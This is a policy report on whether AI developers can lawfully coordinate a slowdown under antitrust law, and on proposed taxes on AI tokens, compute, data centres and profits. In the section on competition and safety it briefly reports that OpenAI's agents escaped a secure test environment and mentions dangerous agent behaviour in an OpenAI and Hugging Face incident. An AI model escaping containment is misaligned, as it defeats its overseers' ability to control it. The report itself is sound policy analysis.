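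The antitrust risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which outsiders test new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to stop together carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

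A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating would help companies trust a pause, but would also increase their legal risk by helping a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners on buildings and bridges, which would endanger the public. The Supreme Court didn't consider whether this was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. Companies that wanted an exception would have to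 get it from Congress.

AI companies would have to argue that cooperation improves competition. They might say that customers can't judge a model's safety before buying it, so shared tests help them choose. That argument works well for shared tests but badly for an agreement to slow down, which would take away some of those customers' choices. The companies could also cite a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an agreement that limited output because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. But the Court still struck the agreement down, and the comparison would be hard to defend because each AI company can plainly build a model without the others.

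Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies that agree to slow down, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider that testing this in court would mean years of litigation, including by state governments, which can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

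### The lawsuit against the four companies

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money.

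The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said that the company's cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

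The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, or three times the loss they can prove. If slower progress cost ten million subscribers just a dollar a month each for a year, the companies would owe $360 million.

The plaintiffs object to private companies making the rules themselves. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or federal agencies for regulation.

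The plaintiffs' weakest point is probably proving that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support a case if each might have acted independently. Praising a rival's essay also falls short of promising to follow it. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, which suggests he thought the real agreement was still to come. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but the companies may have spent those weeks discussing shared tests rather than a slower pace. The plaintiffs must also prove a loss, which means showing how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether the case could go ahead.

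### Ways to make cooperation lawful

A statutory exemption would give the companies the most protection, because it could block private lawsuits as well as government ones. Congress has passed narrower laws of this kind, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes two that it could extend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests allowing such restrictions for a limited time, subject to review, when companies can link them to a specific danger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law altogether when they share information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would cover warnings about dangerous models, but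 not an agreement to stop building them.

A business review letter is quicker to obtain. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says how it thinks antitrust law applies and whether it intends to sue. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so it wouldn't have prevented the *Buist* case. General guidelines on cooperation between competitors have the same limitation. Federal officials withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into what should replace them.

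The companies could also work through a standards body, an organisation that writes technical rules for an industry. Courts usually accept safety standards if the process is fair and companies remain free to compete in other ways. For instance, a body could define how to test a model for cyber capabilities, but a rule on when members could release a model would be harder to defend in court. Companies can also use standards bodies to hurt competitors. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people from a leading maker of boiler parts used their positions on one of its committees to suggest that a rival's product was unsafe.

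A government order avoids the problem because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds the cleanest solution, but an unlikely one in the near term. Informal encouragement wouldn't be enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies weren't immune just because officials knew of their scheme and may have approved of it. The White House's voluntary accord on superintelligence therefore gives companies much less protection than a binding rule would. The government is able to act forcefully. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's.

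None of the American options would settle whether an agreement is legal in other countries. European competition law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, and all four companies sell their products in Europe. It allows agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers, but the companies would have to make that case separately.

The US administration opposes an exemption. It has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises large technology companies, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

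Whether a slowdown would give the companies a moat depends on what they agree to. If four leaders slowed down and left everyone else free to continue, they would lose their lead, which is already only months over the best open-weight models in some areas. They would gain a moat only if the same rules also held back newcomers or cost small companies more than large ones. President Trump has made almost the opposite objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies. A particular rule might protect the companies from competition or bankrupt them, but it is unlikely to do both.

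Hanley and Rao also reject the exemption, which they call a ruse, but they don't want safety talks to stop. They accept that competitors may have good reasons to talk about safety, and they propose a way to structure the talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) polled antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One feared that industries would again use safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another argued that officials shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* decision. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers anonymously and without counts, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure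 of expert opinion.

### Whether competition makes AI less safe

The legal dispute matters largely because competition may make AI less safe. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-known argument that it does. The paper models a race between teams to build the first transformative AI.

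Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to win, to 1, where it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

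Suppose first that two teams compete and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by about d/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the expected gain is the difference, es, times d/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by d, so the expected loss is d/2. Each team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(2e).

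With n equally matched teams, each would have won only one time in n, so the cost of cutting safety falls to d/n. The gain from cutting stays the same. The level of safety becomes

s = μ / (n × e)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity is only one half, it is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Doubling μ has the same effect as halving enmity, because a larger spread of skill makes it harder to win by cutting corners.

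Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's skill. If they know exactly how skilled they all are, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by e, because above that the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Two equally skilled teams would therefore take no precautions. When μ and e are 1, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster with two teams from 50% to 67%.

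An extra team doesn't always add danger, though. Suppose each team knows its own skill but not the others', μ is 1 and enmity is only 0.1. Adding a third team then lowers the average risk from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

The model supports Amodei's worry and is also relevant to competition policies that would create more frontier developers. Splitting one company into several would raise n, while separating a cloud business from a model business could leave n unchanged. OpenAI's charter promises that if another careful project came close to building AI with broadly human-level abilities first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Keeping this unusual promise would lower both n and e, but Felstead points out that doing so might violate the Sherman Act, since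 the other project would presumably have to agree.

But the result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, and that any gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. It also assumes that no customer leaves after an accident, no court awards damages, and no team can make a binding promise to slow down if the others do. Real AI companies release models every few months to customers who can switch, and some safety work makes a product better. For example, an AI agent that doesn't delete a customer's files by mistake is safer and easier to sell.

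Competition might punish unsafe companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top." When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. The *Buist* plaintiffs likewise argue that competing companies will behave more responsibly than companies protected by a private agreement.

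Some recent evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 while competing fiercely for customers. Fortune reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. Anthropic's commercial success also shows that a company can advertise its caution and still lead the market, although customers may have chosen it for its products rather than its caution.

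The evidence on the other side comes partly from people inside the companies. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The employees who signed the July 2026 statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. These statements fit the racing model well, but employees and companies may exaggerate the pressure they are under. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident shows that a leading company's agents can behave dangerously, but not that competition was the cause.

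Much of the disagreement depends on who notices the danger and who suffers from it. Customers will punish a company whose AI leaks their data or makes expensive mistakes. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, and they can't easily tell which company is better protected against one. A company could cut that kind of safety for years without losing a sale. Competition is therefore likely to help with everyday failures but do much less to prevent the disasters Amodei fears, even if his account of hiring is right. Outside evaluators could help by showing buyers and staff the hidden risks. They would do the most good by publishing what they learn about safety rather than capabilities, because in the racing model, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger.

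### What one company can do alone

Anthropic has slowed some of its work without an agreement with rivals. In November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

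The effect on the whole industry may be small. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's competitors can keep going and its own researchers haven't stopped work. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and measures only time, not any improvement in the safety of Anthropic's next model.

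The estimate would also be too low if other companies slowed down too. They wouldn't need an exemption, because American law lets a company slow down in response to a rival as long as the two don't agree to do so. But each company would have to slow down without any promise from the others, and could lose customers if no others did.

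## Taxes on AI use and computing power

A tax could slow every AI company at once, without any agreement between rivals that might break antitrust law. But most of the Americans who proposed AI taxes in 2026 cared more about raising money than slowing AI. They wanted to pay for new jobs if AI destroys old ones, or to compensate communities near data centres.

### What the proposals would tax

A compute tax falls on the computing power that companies use to train or run AI models. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) describes how the idea moved from the fringes into mainstream economic debate that spring. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the proceeds of an AI tax to go directly to the public. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who sees a compute tax as a sensible way to slow automation. Supporters haven't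 settled on a rate.

According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, the investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, which commercial AI providers would pay. Open-source models and models that people run on their own devices would be exempt. Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which implies at least 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year. He hopes it will lead companies to waste fewer tokens, easing the strain on the power grid.

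Other proposed token taxes are much vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, suggested a tax of "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process. If the unit were a token, a tenth of a cent would come to $1,000 per million tokens, 2,000 times Cuban's upper limit.

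Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also called for a "token tax", but his would send 3% of the revenue a model earned to the government for redistribution. He told interviewers that this was obviously not in his economic interest, according to The Decoder. In June he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, as Fortune (2026) reported. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay 10% on its own token use.

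In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two fellow Democrats introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies based on either tokens or revenue. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to the House committees on education and workforce and on ways and means, according to the U.S. Congress's entry for the bill. A large AI company would pay the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed and 3% of its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with affiliates. It would pay the token-based amount only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if it gave its chatbot away or used its models mostly in-house.

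The bill's tax rates depend on unemployment. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the starting rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5%, and rise automatically above that. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who have given up looking for work. The rates would rise whatever the cause of the unemployment, so an ordinary recession would also raise the tax, just as AI companies' customers were cutting back. The Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency. The revenue would fund a new agency to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care.

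Several Democrats would tax data centres. Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, proposes an excise on the energy they use, with larger centres paying more, but gives no rate. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At that rate, a 100-megawatt centre running at full power all year would pay about $8.8 million.

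Senator Ron Wyden's plan is the most detailed. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by his Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, suggests taxing the revenue of US data-centre operators at a "low single-digit rate". It would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including one that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it.

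Taxing data-centre revenue is difficult when a company like Google uses its own data centres, because there is no sale to tax. Wyden's staff would therefore estimate a minimum revenue, equal to the centre's costs plus a normal profit, and tax that figure if it was higher than actual sales. This rule might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold to such large companies.

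### Flat charges and percentages

Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs 50 cents. A flat charge of 50 cents per million would add 5% to the price of the first and 100% to the price of the second. Smaller developers often compete on price, so a flat charge may favour the largest firms, which sell the most expensive models, although they also sell cheap ones. The effect would be weaker under Cuban's plan because it exempts open-source models, which are often the cheapest.

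Falling prices make the problem worse. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate by the critic Dave Friedman that prices per token have fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. That probably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, since the newest models remain expensive. After one such year, a model as capable as the $10 one would cost 5 cents, and the 50-cent charge would be ten times its price, so legislators would have to keep changing the rate.

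A tax set as a percentage of revenue adjusts automatically to the price of each model. Amodei's 3% tax would add 30 cents to the price of the expensive model and 1.5 cents to the price of the cheap one. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue, slightly more than Anthropic reportedly had in May, would pay $1.5 billion.

A revenue tax takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, gives the example of a data centre with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit, a 15% margin. A 3% tax on its revenue would cost $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. In Charlotte, North Carolina, its total tax bill would rise from 24% to 44% of profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where local taxes are much higher, it would rise from 80% to 100%. A company with a 40% margin would lose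 only 7.5% of its profit to the same tax.

Michel's figures assume that the operator can't raise its prices. That is realistic only until companies build fewer data centres and customers start to pay part of the tax. Even then, a revenue tax would hurt weaker competitors most, so it is a poor way to spread market power. A tax on profits avoids this problem but is harder to collect.

### Counting tokens

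Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the think tank American Action Forum, doubts that officials could define a token. He told Bloomberg Government that programs can divide and rearrange digital data endlessly, and that a government will have trouble taxing something it can't identify. Casar replied in The American Prospect that AI companies already measure usage so they know what to charge their largest customers.

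Casar's reply shows that tokens can be counted, but the taxpayer decides how large a token is. Each developer designs its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Under a flat charge per token, a company could halve its tax by making each token cover twice as much text. The same sentence can also require more tokens in one language than in another, so speakers of some languages would pay more. Taxing the value of tokens, as Casar's bill does, avoids most of these problems, as long as the tokens have a market price.

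*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, proposes a token tax with an audit system. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill and would apply only to sales to final users by AI companies above a certain revenue. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report the tax owed.

The cloud company would first try to verify the token count from its own logs, without seeing inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a "norm rate" based on the average number of tokens such a model uses. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil. As a last resort, the developer would have to show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

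Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last step would work today. A developer could split the same text into fewer tokens, secretly run a cheaper model, or hide the tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. The audit would also be weak when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, because Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on that firm and it would be checking itself.

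Officials may not need most of this system for paid services. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, they can compare the company's accounts with its customers' invoices, as they do for other sales taxes. Token counts matter more when there is no bill, such as when a company runs a model for its own staff.

These private uses are also the easiest to hide. Cuban would leave local models untaxed, which would give customers a reason to switch to them. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would make a company that deploys an open-weight model pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Officials would then have to work out why the company had employed fewer people. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that reports how owners use it. Palmer Luckey, founder of the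 weapons maker Anduril, objects that a token tax would lead the government to track all AI use and punish people who failed to report theirs. His objection would grow stronger as officials taxed more of the use of local models.

A tax on computing operations might be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues point out that it would fall whenever a model became more efficient. If a developer halved the operations needed to write a web page, the tax would halve too, even though the page was worth as much as before. Albrecht adds that legislators would have trouble deciding which computing to tax. The same chip can train a language model or render a video game, and phones use AI to correct spelling. He expects that companies would relabel their work to avoid a narrow definition, and that a broad one would cover everything with a processor.

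### Restraint or revenue

In the Tax Policy Center article *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax on AI can't both restrain it much and raise a lot of money, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax. A tax on training compute discourages training, and it also raises less as developers learn to train models with less computing.

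How severe this conflict is depends on the tax rate and on how customers respond. Suppose AI companies sell $50 billion of services, pass the whole tax on to customers, and lose about 2% of their business for every 1% rise in price. A tax at rate t then raises

$50 billion × t / (1 + t)²

| Tax rate | Fall in AI use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | $1.4 billion |
| 100% | 75% | $12.5 billion |
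| 400% | 96% | $8 billion |

In this example, raising the tax reduces AI use and brings in more revenue until the tax doubles the price. Gordon and Patel's conflict begins only beyond that point, where a higher tax still reduces use but brings in less revenue. A government could therefore slow AI considerably and still collect plenty of money, as governments do with tobacco. But customers who could easily switch to untaxed models would cut back more. If they bought 5% less for every 1% rise in price, revenue would peak at a tax rate of just 25%.

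The percentage rates proposed in 2026 are so low that they would do little of either. US payroll taxes will bring in about $1.8 trillion this year, according to Bloomberg Government. AI companies would need $600 billion of taxable revenue for a 3% levy to replace 1% of that. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, sees the small sums as reasonable insurance, since the tax will raise little unless AI replaces millions of workers, in which case it will provide money when workers need it.

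Governments may not need a new tax. Gordon and Patel cite simulations by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the US budget in every scenario, because growth gives the government more income to tax. In three decades, federal debt would be lower than official projections by 39% to 49% of national income, though still higher than today. By contrast, in the worst case studied by Windfall Trust, a charity concerned with AI's economic effects, lost jobs would cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily than introduce a new tax, since much of the gain from AI is likely to go to capital.

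### Why economists prefer to tax consumption

Many economists would oppose a compute tax even if it raised more money, mainly because of a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It holds that, under certain conditions, a government shouldn't tax the things businesses use to make other things. For example, suppose a hospital can have a scan read by AI for $100 or by an older method for $102. A 3% tax raises the price of the AI to $103, so the hospital uses the older method. The government collects nothing, and each scan now costs $2 more in labour and equipment.

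In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this theorem to AI. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription, and exempt those that businesses buy. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. By their reasoning, Steyer would tax the wrong buyers, because his tax would fall on companies' use of AI and spare consumers. Casar's bill would tax sales to both.

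Albrecht agrees about the steel but thinks the exemption leaves little reason for a special AI tax. A token tax on consumers alone is just a sales tax on one product. A general sales tax would be simpler, because officials wouldn't need to know whether a person or a machine had done the work.

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on computing would do more harm than good unless AI systems begin to run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Little of that output would reach human consumers, so a tax on consumption would miss it. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, balancing revenue now against leaving the capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at around 4%.

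Their advice is about raising money, and they explicitly set aside taxes meant to reduce harm AI might do, including existential risk. Korinek is an unpaid member of an Anthropic advisory council, though Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

A separate economic principle, due to Arthur Pigou, supports a tax on activities that harm outsiders, equal to the harm they cause. Albrecht argues that computing may benefit outsiders instead, because developers learn from each other and new uses of AI help people who never paid for them. In that case a government should subsidise it, although he doubts that anyone knows how to do this well. If AI development risks a catastrophe for outsiders, Pigou's principle supports a tax. But tokens are a poor measure of danger, since a million tokens of homework help would be taxed as much as a million tokens of hacking.

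### When a tax on automation makes sense

The theorem assumes that the government can set different taxes for different kinds of workers. Real governments can't easily do this, and *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) shows that a temporary robot tax may be worthwhile in that case.

In their model, robots replace routine workers and make skilled, non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes, not their jobs or hours. If it offers generous low-income support, skilled workers can claim it too by working only a few hours. A robot tax raises routine workers' wages relative to skilled workers' wages. Skilled workers then have to work longer to earn the same low income, so fewer claim the support, and the government can offer more help.

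The best tax in the model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and nothing after that. It is temporary because it helps older workers, who can no longer retrain, but would discourage young people from learning non-routine skills if it lasted. In an article for VoxEU, an economics site, Guerreiro and his co-authors explain that when the economy changed more slowly, older workers could keep their jobs while their children adapted. They see the speed of automation as the reason to act this time.

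Guerreiro and colleagues make a different argument from Bill Gates, who has called for taxes on robots and AI tokens to make up for lost income tax. In their model, automation increases total tax revenue, so there is no loss to replace. They also warn that governments would be tempted to extend the tax every decade, which would defeat its purpose.

The result may not carry over to AI that does skilled work. Language models write software and draft contracts, which tend to be well-paid jobs. If AI pushed wages in those jobs down towards those of other workers, a tax on AI could widen the gap again. How the best tax changes over time also depends on the model. Slavík and Yazici used a related model without technical progress or a choice of skills, and found that the best tax on equipment rises over time.

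Korinek has also argued for taxing automation. He and Joseph Stiglitz argue, in work summarised by Korinek and Lockwood, that taxing machines that replace workers encourages companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. Such a tax is worthwhile when it is costly to help people through taxes and benefits alone, but it stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless. The case for both exceptions is therefore strongest early in the transition, while displaced workers still have skills worth protecting.

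### Correcting the existing bias towards machines

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, would start with the taxes that companies already pay. He told the Wall Street Journal, as PYMNTS reports, that a company pays less tax overall when it replaces workers with machines, mainly because it no longer owes payroll tax on those workers.

A company can usually deduct spending on either workers or AI from its taxable profit, but it owes payroll tax only on workers. For a worker paid $50,000, that tax is about $3,800, so to keep the job the worker must be worth nearly 8% more to the company than $50,000 of AI. The gap can be larger when a company borrows to buy equipment, deducts the full cost at once and then deducts the interest too. Korinek and Lockwood note that these deductions can turn the tax on the investment into a subsidy.

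Warren and Casar make the same complaint about the tax system and use it to argue for taxing AI. A levy on AI could close the gap, but it would also fall on AI that helps workers do their jobs. A payroll tax cut would also close the gap, without requiring a definition of a token. But cutting payroll taxes by a tenth would cost about $180 billion a year, 18 times what Cuban expects his charge to raise.

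Limiting tax deductions for equipment would cost the government nothing, but economists disagree about it. According to Leddy, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, would change the rules to treat automation and labour roughly equally. Wyden would single out data centres, but the Tax Foundation opposes this and prefers to tax the profits they eventually make. Neither approach would do much to limit AI power, because the largest developers could keep building at close to their present pace.

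### Whether companies would move abroad

Albrecht's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that a US compute tax would send investment to other countries without slowing AI worldwide. Albrecht expects developers to move training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. Unlike land, data centres can be built elsewhere, and their customers may not notice the difference.

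Irwin and colleagues reply that the government can tax AI where people use it. If an American customer paid a 3% tax on every AI service, moving the data center to Mexico wouldn't reduce the tax. Countries without AI companies of their own could collect the tax too. This answer works for taxes on tokens or revenue, but not for taxes on US data centers or the electricity they use.

Wyden's staff would tax data centres in space that serve American customers, but haven't decided what to do about those in other countries. They say only that a rule against avoidance should take account of America's lead in infrastructure and of how far barriers other than tax would keep data centres at home. They also note that the largest cloud companies were set to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. That much spending suggests a small tax wouldn't end the boom, but it doesn't show where companies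 would build. ITIF reports that AI companies have begun looking for sites abroad as state and federal policymakers push back against building at home.

Taxing customers creates a diplomatic problem for countries other than the United States, because most of the companies that would pay are American. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and cite the EU's success in passing its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A small country that acted alone would be easier to pressure.

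Data centres moving abroad would be a bigger problem for a tax meant to slow AI than for one meant to raise revenue. A tax on American customers would still raise money if the data centres moved, but a tax on American computing would no longer raise money or slow AI. The move could also give foreign governments more control over the hardware that advanced AI depends on.

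## Taxes on AI profits and public ownership stakes

Taxes on tokens or computing make AI more expensive to use. A government that wants a share of AI companies' wealth without raising prices can tax their profits or become a part owner. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed taking half of every large AI company. President Trump and some of the companies have shown interest in smaller stakes.

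### Why a tax on economic rent does little to slow AI

Suppose a company with no close rival sells a chatbot subscription that costs it $5 a month to provide. It can sell 10 million subscriptions at $30 or 18 million at $20. The lower price brings in more profit, $270 million a month against $250 million, so the company charges $20. If the government takes half the profit, the company keeps $135 million at the lower price and $125 million at the higher one, and still charges $20. A tax of $5 per subscription would instead reduce profit to $180 million at the lower price and $200 million at the higher one, so the company would charge $30 and lose 8 million customers.

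The same reasoning applies to investment if the tax falls only on economic rent. If investors would build a data centre for a return of $1 billion a year and it earns them $3 billion, the rent is the extra $2 billion. A 50% tax on that rent takes $1 billion and leaves them with $2 billion, which is still more than they needed, so they build the data centre anyway. The shareholders are poorer, but the company trains the same models on the same chips, so AI advances about as fast as before.

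Rent is harder to identify when companies take large risks. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on a model, and only one succeeds, earning $60 billion. The winner appears to have made $50 billion of rent, but the five together made only $10 billion. If the government took half of the winner's $50 billion, the five would have spent $50 billion to keep $35 billion, and investors who expected that wouldn't fund them. The government would also have to refund half of what each loser spent, or $5 billion per company. It would then collect $25 billion, pay out $20 billion and keep $5 billion, which is half of the industry's profit. Few legislators would want to send $5 billion to a failed AI company, but without refunds the tax would discourage the riskiest projects.

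### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would make large AI companies pay a tax in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. Sanders argues that the companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth.

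The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about a fiftieth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

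Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the fund would own half of the AI business only. This structural separation differs from the one Narechania and Sitaraman want. Google could probably keep its chips, AI data centres and Gemini together, but it would have to separate them from its search and advertising businesses.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives on each company's board as those shares allowed. The representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt the other shareholders. The fund would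 receive shares of every class in proportion, so a founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the direct payments could start at more than $1,000 a person. The Treasury would value listed shares at their market price and unlisted shares by their latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method.

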